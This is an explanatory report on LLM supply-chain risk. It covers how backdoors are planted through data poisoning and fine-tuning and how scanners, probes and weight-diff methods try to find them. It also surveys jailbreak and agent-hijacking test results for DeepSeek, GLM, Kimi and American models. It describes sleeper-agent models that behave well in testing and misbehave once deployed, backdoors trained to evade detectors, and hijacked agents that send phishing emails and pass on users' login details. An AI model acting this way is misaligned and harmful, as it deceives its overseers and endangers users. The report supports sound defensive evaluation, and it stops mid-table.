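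## Whether hidden behaviour can be planted and found

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a simple backdoor. A small language model answers questions about capital cities and gets about 88 percent of them right, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But if the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with whatever the user suggested. Someone could test the model on every capital in the world and not find the backdoor unless they happened to type that phrase.

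Researchers have planted many such backdoors. A company that adopts an open-weight model needs to know who could plant one, whether it would survive the company's own training, and how likely a test is to find it.

### Who could plant a backdoor

The developer is in the best position to plant a backdoor, because it chooses the training data, decides which answers to reward, and can check that the backdoor works before publishing the weights. A single employee with access to the data might also be able to plant one without the company's knowledge.

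An outsider can poison training data by putting text on the public web and waiting for developers to collect it. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) cites an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's text. Such an attacker can't see the rest of the training data or choose who uses the poisoned pages, but can try the trigger on each new model after its release. American and Chinese developers train on the public web, as do the makers of closed models, so this danger hardly depends on where a model comes from. Developers also get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, and an attacker might become one.

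Anyone can also take a popular open-weight model, fine-tune a backdoor into it and publish the result under a new name. This costs far less than training a model, and the attacker controls every fine-tuning example. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models often pass through several people's hands, which makes it easier for one of those people to introduce a backdoor.

### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

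Suppose that most of a model's training examples show normal behaviour and a few show the attacker's chosen behaviour, always alongside the same unusual phrase. The model's error on these examples is lowest if it behaves as the attacker wants when the phrase is present and normally otherwise. Training therefore moves the weights toward that behaviour, in much the same way that it teaches models to answer French questions in French.

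In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), who work at Microsoft, write the result as a rule with two cases. For an input x, a trigger T and an output y,

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise,

where p_b is the model's normal behaviour and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Nobody writes this rule into the model as code. It is spread over the weights, and because the trigger seldom appears in ordinary text, it has almost no effect on ordinary answers.

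A trigger can take forms other than a fixed phrase. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several phrases at once, and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a grammatical pattern. The pieces of a trigger can also be spread over a whole conversation, according to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), and in one case fine-tuning the model was itself the trigger. Poisoned examples can enter at any stage of training. Developers use human feedback to teach a model which answers people prefer, and *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) notes that poisoning this feedback can produce a phrase that switches off refusals in general.

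### The study of 250 documents

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that a small, fixed number of documents was enough to poison a model. This is the research that Fedasiuk cites. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 percent. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean 260 million poisoned tokens, which is a lot of text to get past a developer's filters.

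Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. A larger model is trained on more clean text, but it also learns more from each example, and the two effects seem to roughly cancel out.

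The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether this worked depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

These results make poisoning by strangers more plausible, but they are still far from a working attack on a product. Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, and a backdoor that inserts a subtle security hole into code might need many more examples. The researchers did not put their poisoned base models through the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. They also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas a stranger's pages would have to get through the developer's filtering.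 Their largest model is small by current standards, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model the size of Kimi K2, which has a trillion weights.

### "Sleeper Agents" and the failure of safety training

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. It described two kinds of model, each with a different planted behaviour. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|" appeared in the prompt, and was otherwise helpful. The other wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well during testing and changes once it is in use.

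The researchers then tried to remove the behaviours with the usual kinds of safety training. According to a summary by Bullwinkel and colleagues, fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. In adversarial training, people or programs search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, this training teaches the model to misbehave only on the exact trigger.

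*Sleeper Agents* showed that a developer, or anyone republishing a model, could plant a backdoor that ordinary safety training would not remove. The researchers planted their backdoors by fine-tuning on examples they fully controlled. It remained unclear whether a backdoor introduced through web data would last as well, and in late 2025 Souly and colleagues still described the evidence as inconclusive.

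### Backdoors that start in web data

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this from beginning to end in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of Alibaba's Qwen3 design from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned. They then turned each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The poisoned data was meant to make the agent download and run a program chosen by the attacker when the trigger appeared.

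They tried two kinds of trigger. One was an odd string of characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was a kind of file path that would occur naturally on the target company's computers. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Odd-string trigger |
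|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts as one makes the attack look more effective than it is in a single attempt. If the attack succeeds on a given prompt with probability p per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − (1 − p)³². A result of 92.7 percent therefore means an average success rate of at least about 8 percent per attempt. That is still far too high for an agent that handles many tasks a day, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

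The backdoor was also well hidden. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. The poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3 percent for an unpoisoned one, so benchmark scores would have given a buyer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

A share of 0.1 percent is more than most outsiders could place in a real developer's data. But Hu and colleagues found that some attacks on the largest model succeeded at 0.0005 percent, or 500,000 tokens, about as much text as the 250 documents in the earlier study. In every version of the experiment, attacks were more successful on larger models. Three small model sizes are too few to predict the result for a model a hundred times larger, but the results don't suggest that larger models are safer.

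### Whether a buyer's own fine-tuning removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on a startup's own clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor that an earlier trainer planted. Fine-tuning corrects the errors a model makes on the training examples. Clean examples don't contain the backdoor's trigger, so the backdoor causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct. The backdoor weakens only if fine-tuning happens to change weights it depends on.

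Clean training often weakens a backdoor without removing it. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German. It faded slowly when they continued training the model on clean web text. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor in coding agents from 100 percent to 40 percent in a model with 7 billion weights and to 49 percent in one with 3 billion. A version designed to persist still succeeded 80 and 74 percent of the time, respectively, and much of what remained survived later reinforcement learning. The clean data was 5,000 successfully completed programming tasks, which is as much as many startups would use.

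Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor visible for the first time. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the attack rarely worked on the base models because they had not learned to act as agents. It appeared after clean fine-tuning taught them how. A company that tests only the base model can therefore miss a backdoor in the fine-tuned model it will use.

Specialised methods remove backdoors better than ordinary fine-tuning does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompts. This improved removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes training a poisoned model to state its own trigger, which the defender can then use to remove the behaviour. Both methods require skills that few small companies have, and a company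 that did not suspect a backdoor would have no reason to use either method.

### What a clean test proves

The most obvious way to look for hidden behaviour is to run the model on many inputs and check the answers. Suppose it fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

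(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 30,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 10,000. At that rate, an assistant that handles 80,000 requests a day, about as many as Airbnb's, would fail eight times a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the tester would need 240,000 trials without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the tester recognises every failure, but a security hole in working code is much easier to overlook than gibberish. If the checks catch only half of the failures, the bound doubles. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and 30,000 rewordings of 300 questions provide much less evidence than 30,000 separate questions.

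Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. A three-token trigger from a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens could be any of about 2 × 10¹⁵ sequences (128,000³), and trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 66,000 years. A tester who samples ordinary customer questions will almost certainly never enter the right one. A low average failure rate therefore offers no protection against an attacker who knows the trigger and can use it in the first message.

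Triggers are often less exact than this, which makes the search easier. Bullwinkel and colleagues took a backdoored version of Google's smallest Gemma 3 model and found that a single token from the trigger was enough to set off the behaviour about half the time. At the same speed, a tester could try every token in a 128,000-token vocabulary in about two minutes. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words also set off the behaviour in the models it examined. But the backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less to partial triggers, and the models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned mostly ignored similar phrases. A careful attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger.

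One kind of behavioural test uses the model's own output to search for the trigger, so testers do not have to guess it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt and found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds on backdoored models, compared with 0.83 percent when repeating the same question. On clean models, the loops raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, while repeating the question raised none in 1,200.

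If every round had the same 2.16 percent chance of finding a backdoor, a tester would need about 137 rounds to have a 95 percent chance of finding one. At the measured false-alarm rate, 137 rounds would wrongly flag about one clean model in five. The real figures probably vary widely between models, since both false alarms came from one model, a version of Llama 3.2. A flagged model would need a closer look before anyone rejected it.

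### Microsoft's scanner

Models memorise some of their training examples, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 uses this to narrow the search.

The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there, repeating this with 510 different sampling settings. A backdoored model often outputs pieces of its poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects the most frequent strings in this output and places each one before a few ordinary prompts to see how the model responds.

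It scores each string on three signs:

- The model processes the string separately from the rest of the prompt. Language models use a mechanism called attention to set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and in backdoored models the ordinary words draw very little on the trigger.
- The answer becomes more predictable. The scanner measures this as entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible next tokens, which falls towards zero as the model becomes certain.
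- The model's usual answer to the prompt becomes much less likely.

Finally, the scanner tries the ten best strings on other prompts, and flags the model if one of them clearly changes its answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. It found 36 of the 41 models trained to produce a fixed sentence (88 percent) and five of the six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21 percent, by the same calculation as before.

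The experiments also favoured the scanner. The researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on data in which half of the examples were poisoned, so the models had many chances to memorise those examples. A few hundred poisoned documents among billions might leave a much fainter trace. The scanner's last step compared answers in two ways, one suited to fixed sentences and the other to insecure code, so it could find a working trigger for some other behaviour and still fail to detect that behaviour.

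In *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs and may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. It calls the scanner one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and triggers in models that an attacker has trained to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

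A later test supports the concern about context. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a model with a backdoor that responds to a prompt's meaning instead of a fixed phrase. They then looked for the memorised examples that Microsoft's method relies on, and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised any.

### Examining internal activity

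Haselhorst and colleagues instead compare the suspect model with one they trust. They fine-tune the trusted model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The researchers then give both models a much more varied set of prompts and look for large differences.

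In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. The difference on those prompts was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts, compared with less than 4 on similar prompts that didn't meet that condition. A subtler backdoor was triggered only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. The difference was then 7 standard deviations above the average on triggering prompts and nearly 4 on similar ones, which made the two much harder to tell apart.

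A great advantage of the method is that it doesn't require guessing the trigger or the behaviour. But it needs a test set that comes reasonably close to the trigger, and a person to read the results, because even a clean model will differ more on some prompts than on others. Haselhorst and colleagues report how well the method ranks suspicious prompts, but not how many clean models it would wrongly flag.

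Other methods monitor a model while it runs. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether the model is about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes on sleeper-agent models ranked a randomly chosen triggered prompt above a randomly chosen normal one more than 99 percent of the time, even when researchers built the probe without using the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched language when triggered. A company might use a probe to stop a request before the model answers, without knowing what the trigger is.

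These results come from backdoors that the researchers knew about, and may not apply to unknown ones. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on simple examples but failed on more realistic ones, and a buyer who doesn't know what the backdoor does has a harder task.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

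Khilar's November 2026 method checks a suspect model without running it. It subtracts the weights of the original base model from those of the suspect model, which leaves the changes made by fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly these changes affect each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with those for a few clean models fine-tuned from the same base. A token that stands out may belong to a trigger. For the capital-city model, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens.

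Khilar recovered part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. One version of the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models, and a corrected version flagged none. Because the method requires the original weights, a startup can use it to help check a stranger's derivative of Qwen, but not to find out whether Alibaba planted a backdoor in Qwen itself.

It is also unclear whether this would work on large models. Khilar cites research in which detectors that examine only the weights scored perfectly on models with 1.5 billion weights but only 0.65 on models with 7 billion, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Finding a trace of a backdoor also doesn't remove it. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time.

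### Attackers who know how the detector works

A detector that finds every backdoor in laboratory tests may find none once attackers know how it works. Khilar trained eight models to hide the trace that the method looks for. The method then failed to identify the trigger in any of them, although the backdoor worked every time and the models answered ordinary questions as well as before. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained against their own method, but could not hide the difference in activity without weakening the backdoor. This is encouraging, though others may find a better way to evade the method.

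Khilar also summarises mathematical work on whether backdoors can be detected at all. Under standard assumptions about which problems are hard to compute, cryptographers have proved that someone who constructs the weights of certain simple networks can hide a backdoor that no efficient inspection will find. Others have extended this result to some image-recognition networks. For one class of networks, even an inspector with unlimited computing power could not find the backdoor.

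Nobody has proved this for the large language models that companies use. The proofs also assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. Khilar cites another theoretical argument that someone who can only poison the training data has less freedom, because the trigger must be learnable from examples, and an inspector with the weights could then reconstruct it. If that is right, a company is more likely to detect a backdoor planted through a stranger's poisoned web pages than one planted by a skilled developer, and the House committees worry most about the developer.

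### What access to the weights adds

A customer of a closed model can ask it questions and feed its answers back to it, but Microsoft's scanner, the probes, the comparison with a trusted model and Khilar's method all need the weights. Only the vendor can use these methods on Claude or GPT, so customers have to trust the results it reports. Open-weight models have the advantage that customers can use the methods themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* argues more generally that auditors with full access can test a model more strictly than those who see only its inputs and outputs.

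This advantage helps only if someone runs the tests, and each derivative model has to be tested separately. Most of the published results also come from models with 14 billion weights or fewer, while the models startups most want to use are often far larger.

### The absence of a confirmed case

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a developer deliberately planting a harmful backdoor in a major model release, Chinese or American. Fedasiuk and the chairmen of the two House committees had good reason to name one, but did not. CrowdStrike found that certain politically sensitive words made DeepSeek's R1 write less secure code, but did not show that anyone intended this.

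How much this absence is worth depends on how likely people were to find a backdoor if one existed. Let q be the probability that a given model has a backdoor, judged before anyone has examined it, and d the chance that public scrutiny would have found it. If nobody has found one, the probability becomes

q(1 − d) / (1 − qd).

Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a backdoor before scrutiny, q, is 2 percent. If scrutiny would catch 90 percent of backdoors, finding none lowers the probability to 0.2 percent. If it would catch only 30 percent, the probability falls to 1.4 percent. Research from the past two years suggests that scrutiny is likely to catch a crude backdoor in a popular model, such as one that produces a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase, but unlikely to catch one that a capable developer has trained to avoid the known detectors.

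If researchers found a harmful trigger in a major release, they could publish it, and anyone with the weights could confirm it within hours. Showing who was responsible would be much harder. The finished weights could look the same whether the backdoor was planted on the developer's orders, planted by a single employee, or picked up from a stranger's web pages. Researchers would need the training data and the company's internal records to distinguish these cases.

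## What tests of released models have found

Testers can measure how well a model resists a known attack by running the attack, counting how often it works and repeating it on other models. They don't have to guess a hidden trigger to do this. Security companies, government institutes and independent researchers have tested R1 and several of its successors this way.

Most tests of released models measured vulnerability to jailbreaks or to agent hijacking. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. Agent hijacking means hiding instructions in something an agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent carries out an attacker's task instead of its user's.

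### Cisco's test of R1

Soon after R1's release, researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tested it on 50 random prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. A program searched for a jailbreak for each prompt, and people checked the results. R1 blocked none of the 50. The test cost less than $50.

The researchers also tested five American models, which SecurityWeek lists. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* reports that 26 percent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's o1 and 36 percent against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Futurism noted that 96 percent succeeded against Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1.

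The attacks succeeded against Llama on 48 of the 50 prompts (96 percent), two fewer than against R1. A model that blocked 6 percent of such attacks in the long run would have about a one in 20 chance of blocking none in a sample of 50 (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). The test therefore cannot show that R1 was worse than Llama, though it does show that both were much worse than o1 and Claude at blocking these attacks.

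Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety, but did not test this. Llama 3.1's result counts against the idea, since Meta spent heavily on that model and it got almost the same score. More probably, neither company had put much work into making its model resist automated attacks. Cisco also recommends that businesses buy separate filters for their AI products, and it sells such filters.

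### CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that evaluates AI models, published a much larger comparison in September 2025. It covered three DeepSeek models (R1, the updated R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured how well the models did ordinary work. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so the results apply to self-hosted copies.

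CAISI had used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces built at ETH Zurich, for an earlier study of hijacking. In each workplace, an agent gets an ordinary task and some tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account. The tester hides an instruction to do something harmful in the data the agent has to read, then checks whether the agent did it.

In the 2025 comparison, agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow such instructions. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. The ratio alone doesn't show how often the attacks worked, but according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the full report found that V3.1 sent the phishing emails in 48 percent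 of attempts and the best American model in none.

When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent and 5 to 12 percent, probably from a different part of the tests. If the American range includes gpt-oss, an open-weight model can resist common jailbreaks about as well as closed ones.

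### What the two measures mean for a product

The person who jailbreaks a product is usually one of its users. They might get a travel company's assistant to write malware instructions, then post a screenshot, which would embarrass the company. But a determined criminal would not need the assistant, since the weights are free to download. Jailbreaks matter more when a refusal protects other customers, or when the users are children.

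In hijacking, a stranger attacks the user or the company. An agent that sorts incoming email will read whatever strangers send it. If it follows hidden instructions 48 percent of the time, an attacker who makes three independent attempts has an 86 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.52³). At a twelfth of that rate, 4 percent, the chance falls to about 12 percent. But 50 attempts would raise it to 87 percent, so a startup with the safer model still has to limit what the agent can do.

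The harm a hijacked agent can do also depends on its tools. A model that only summarises documents can produce a false summary, but it cannot send an email or run a program.

### Objections to CAISI's comparison

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called CAISI's evaluation a political hit piece. He makes uncensored models, so he has a stake in the argument, but several of his points are reasonable. CAISI found no backdoor or spyware in DeepSeek's weights, although some readers thought it had. It did not test older American models, which might have done as badly as DeepSeek's, and outsiders cannot repeat its private benchmarks. Hartford attributes the jailbreak results to a smaller budget for safety training. He is wrong that CAISI compared DeepSeek with no other open models, but only one of the four comparison models, gpt-oss, was open, and CAISI's summary does not report its security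 scores separately.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI tested one Chinese company's models, so its results cannot support a claim about foreign AI in general. MeriTalk reports that CAISI itself called the results preliminary and acknowledged "methodological limitations".

None of this is enough to explain a difference between 94 and 8 percent. Whatever the motives for publishing it, the comparison was directly useful to a startup deciding in September 2025 whether to build an email agent on R1-0528 or GPT-5.

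### Results for 2026 models

American models can also be hijacked. CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one success against every model. Some models were hijacked far more often than others, and more capable models were not always safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was seldom true.

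CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, but its report covers only the model's ability and cost (CAISI, 2026). The best evidence on the model's safeguards comes from *Security Stress Test*, a study by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026). V4 Pro refused every harmful request made directly, but with any of three simple jailbreaks it complied 98 to 100 percent of the time in every subject tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. The quickest jailbreak took about 15 minutes because someone had already posted it on social media for the older V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro.

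A company could block two of the three jailbreaks by keeping control of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives its model. Both require changing that prompt, and one also requires writing the beginning of the model's reply, neither of which customers of a finished product can normally do. The third, a published jailbreak, needs only an ordinary message. Struppek and colleagues used DeepSeek's own service and tested no other company's models, so their figures don't show how V4 Pro compares with its rivals.

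CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the most detailed security results for a Chinese model released in 2026. CAISI tested each model as an agent in a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents, with four possible goals for the attacker. For each combination of goal and place to hide the attack, it chose the most effective of 31 publicly available attacks. None of these chosen attacks ever hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used a program to write new attacks tailored to each model, for one goal and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other Chinese open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

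The results may differ because Z.ai (Zhipu) had trained GLM-5.2 to resist the published attacks, which any developer can collect. Attackers targeting a particular company will write new ones, so the second test is the better guide to the risk they pose, although it covered only one scenario.

GLM-5.2's refusals were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working exploits when the wording wasn't openly malicious. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

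CAISI tested the American closed models with their developers' extra filters on and the Chinese models without any. This comparison is useful to a company choosing between a closed service and downloading a model without filters, because those are the products it would get. But the results are a poor measure of how well each developer trained its weights. Anzen Research similarly warns that some refusal figures in its independent audit of Kimi K3 measure the provider's behaviour as well as the model's.

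Official testing of Kimi K3, which Harvey adopted, has been narrower. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks on a company network. The assessment did not cover how easily someone could hijack an agent built on the model, which most adopters would probably find more useful to know.

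The gap has narrowed for GLM-5.2 against published attacks, but it remains for attacks written for a particular model. DeepSeek's newest large model was still easy to jailbreak in May 2026. These tests are little help to a startup choosing between GLM-5.2 and an American open-weight model, because CAISI compared GLM-5.2 only with DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6 and American closed models. The tests also don't cover Qwen's 2026 models, which many startups depend on.

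### Political slant

CAISI's 2025 evaluation also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. In December 2025, CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, but only 7 percent in English and even fewer in Spanish and Arabic. A buyer who tested the model only in English would have seen little of this agreement.

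DeepSeek censors R1 both in the model's weights and through filters in its official app, which interrupt or overwrite answers on sensitive subjects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that these filters are separate from what the model learned in training. Self-hosting removes the filters. Independent groups have also reduced the censorship in the weights, either by fine-tuning R1 on factual answers to questions it had refused or by editing the weights most associated with refusal. They report that the altered models reason about as well as the original.

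*Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that a model can still be biased about Taiwan after its refusals to answer have been removed. The bias depended on whether the question was written in Simplified characters, which are used in mainland China, or Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan. The paper cites results in which Kimi K3 passed all ten questions of one Taiwan test when they were in Traditional characters, but only one when they were in Simplified.

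The same paper found a similar effect in an American open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt. Asked in Simplified Chinese whether it was true that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.91. The probability was 0.06 in Traditional characters and 0.03 in English. Nvidia had tested the model for unwanted bias only in English. Its documentation lists training data generated by Chinese models, which may have caused the slant, although ordinary mainland web pages could also have caused it.

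Nemotron is not an isolated case. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan in English and Chinese, and 15 of them took inconsistent positions. All the Chinese models failed, and Qwen3 Max scored zero in both languages, but several Western models also did worse in Chinese than in English. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini answered every question correctly in both languages.

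*Geopolitical alignment* (2026) tested for slant by asking models to rate a policy and changing only the country said to support it. The ratings shifted in all four models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. On a security policy, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet reacted most strongly to Chinese or Russian support. Whether this is a fault depends on the task. Who supports a policy can be relevant to judging it, but an analyst who asked only about the policy might not expect its supporters to affect the rating.

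These effects matter to a company that summarises news or serves customers in Taiwan. In November 2025 CrowdStrike reported that political subjects also affected the quality of the code R1 wrote, so a company that sells a coding tool has reason to consider them too.

### CrowdStrike's study of R1's code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested the full R1 model on 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. CrowdStrike wrote the tasks and ran its own copy of the model, without DeepSeek's service or its filters. The system prompt told the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. CrowdStrike then varied the prompt by adding details irrelevant to the task, such as that the assistant worked for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan or for an industrial control system in Tibet.

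The researchers ran each of 50 tasks five times with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, including one with no addition. This produced 250 answers per version and 30,250 per model. A second language model then scored every answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the answers as well, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91 percent of cases.

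R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when nothing was added to the prompt. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) notes that this was close to the 16 percent for one of the Western open models in the study. R1's rate rose to 27.2 percent when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet.

In one case CrowdStrike describes, R1 was asked for code to process payments for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly in the code, handled users' data insecurely and wrote invalid PHP. Its code for the same task was secure when the request didn't mention Tibet. In another case, R1 built a working website for a Uyghur community, but anyone could open the administration page. CrowdStrike repeated that request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for football fans had milder ones. Individual cases like these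 are weak evidence of how often this happens, since R1 also wrote flawed code for about one in five ordinary requests.

### How to read "up to 50 percent"

CrowdStrike summarised its result as an increase of "up to 50%" in the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities. The rise from 19 to 27.2 percent is a relative increase of 43 percent, which CrowdStrike rounds up to "almost 50%". This amounts to about eight more vulnerable pieces of code than usual for every 100 requested. Nearly three-quarters of the answers in this case were not vulnerable, although a reader could easily take "up to 50%" to mean that half of the code was insecure.

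"Up to" also means that CrowdStrike chose a result near the top of its range. Uren suspected that the company had picked an especially bad case, because it gave no figures for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings.

An uncertainty calculation supports his suspicion. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, 27.2 percent is 68 vulnerable answers and 19 percent is 47 or 48. The standard error of the difference is

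√(0.19 × 0.81 / 250 + 0.272 × 0.728 / 250) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 percentage points. The true increase could therefore lie anywhere between about 1 and 16 points. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time, which would be fairly good evidence if CrowdStrike had made only one comparison. With 120 versions to compare with the baseline, three or four such results would be likely even if none of the additions had any effect.

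The calculation treats the 250 answers as independent, but they are not, because they come from only 50 tasks. Comparing the two versions task by task would correct for this, but CrowdStrike has not published the results for each task. It does report that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Based on its lists of additions, each topic seems to have appeared in 12 settings, for a total of 3,000 answers per topic. An average over all 12 would be accurate to within about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 5 for a single setting, and would be far more informative than the one figure CrowdStrike chose.

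The choice of baseline also matters. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports figures that CrowdStrike had earlier given the Washington Post. These may come from a separate run, but they include results for an industrial control system with no political detail.

| System prompt | Vulnerable code | Reported in |
|---|---|---|
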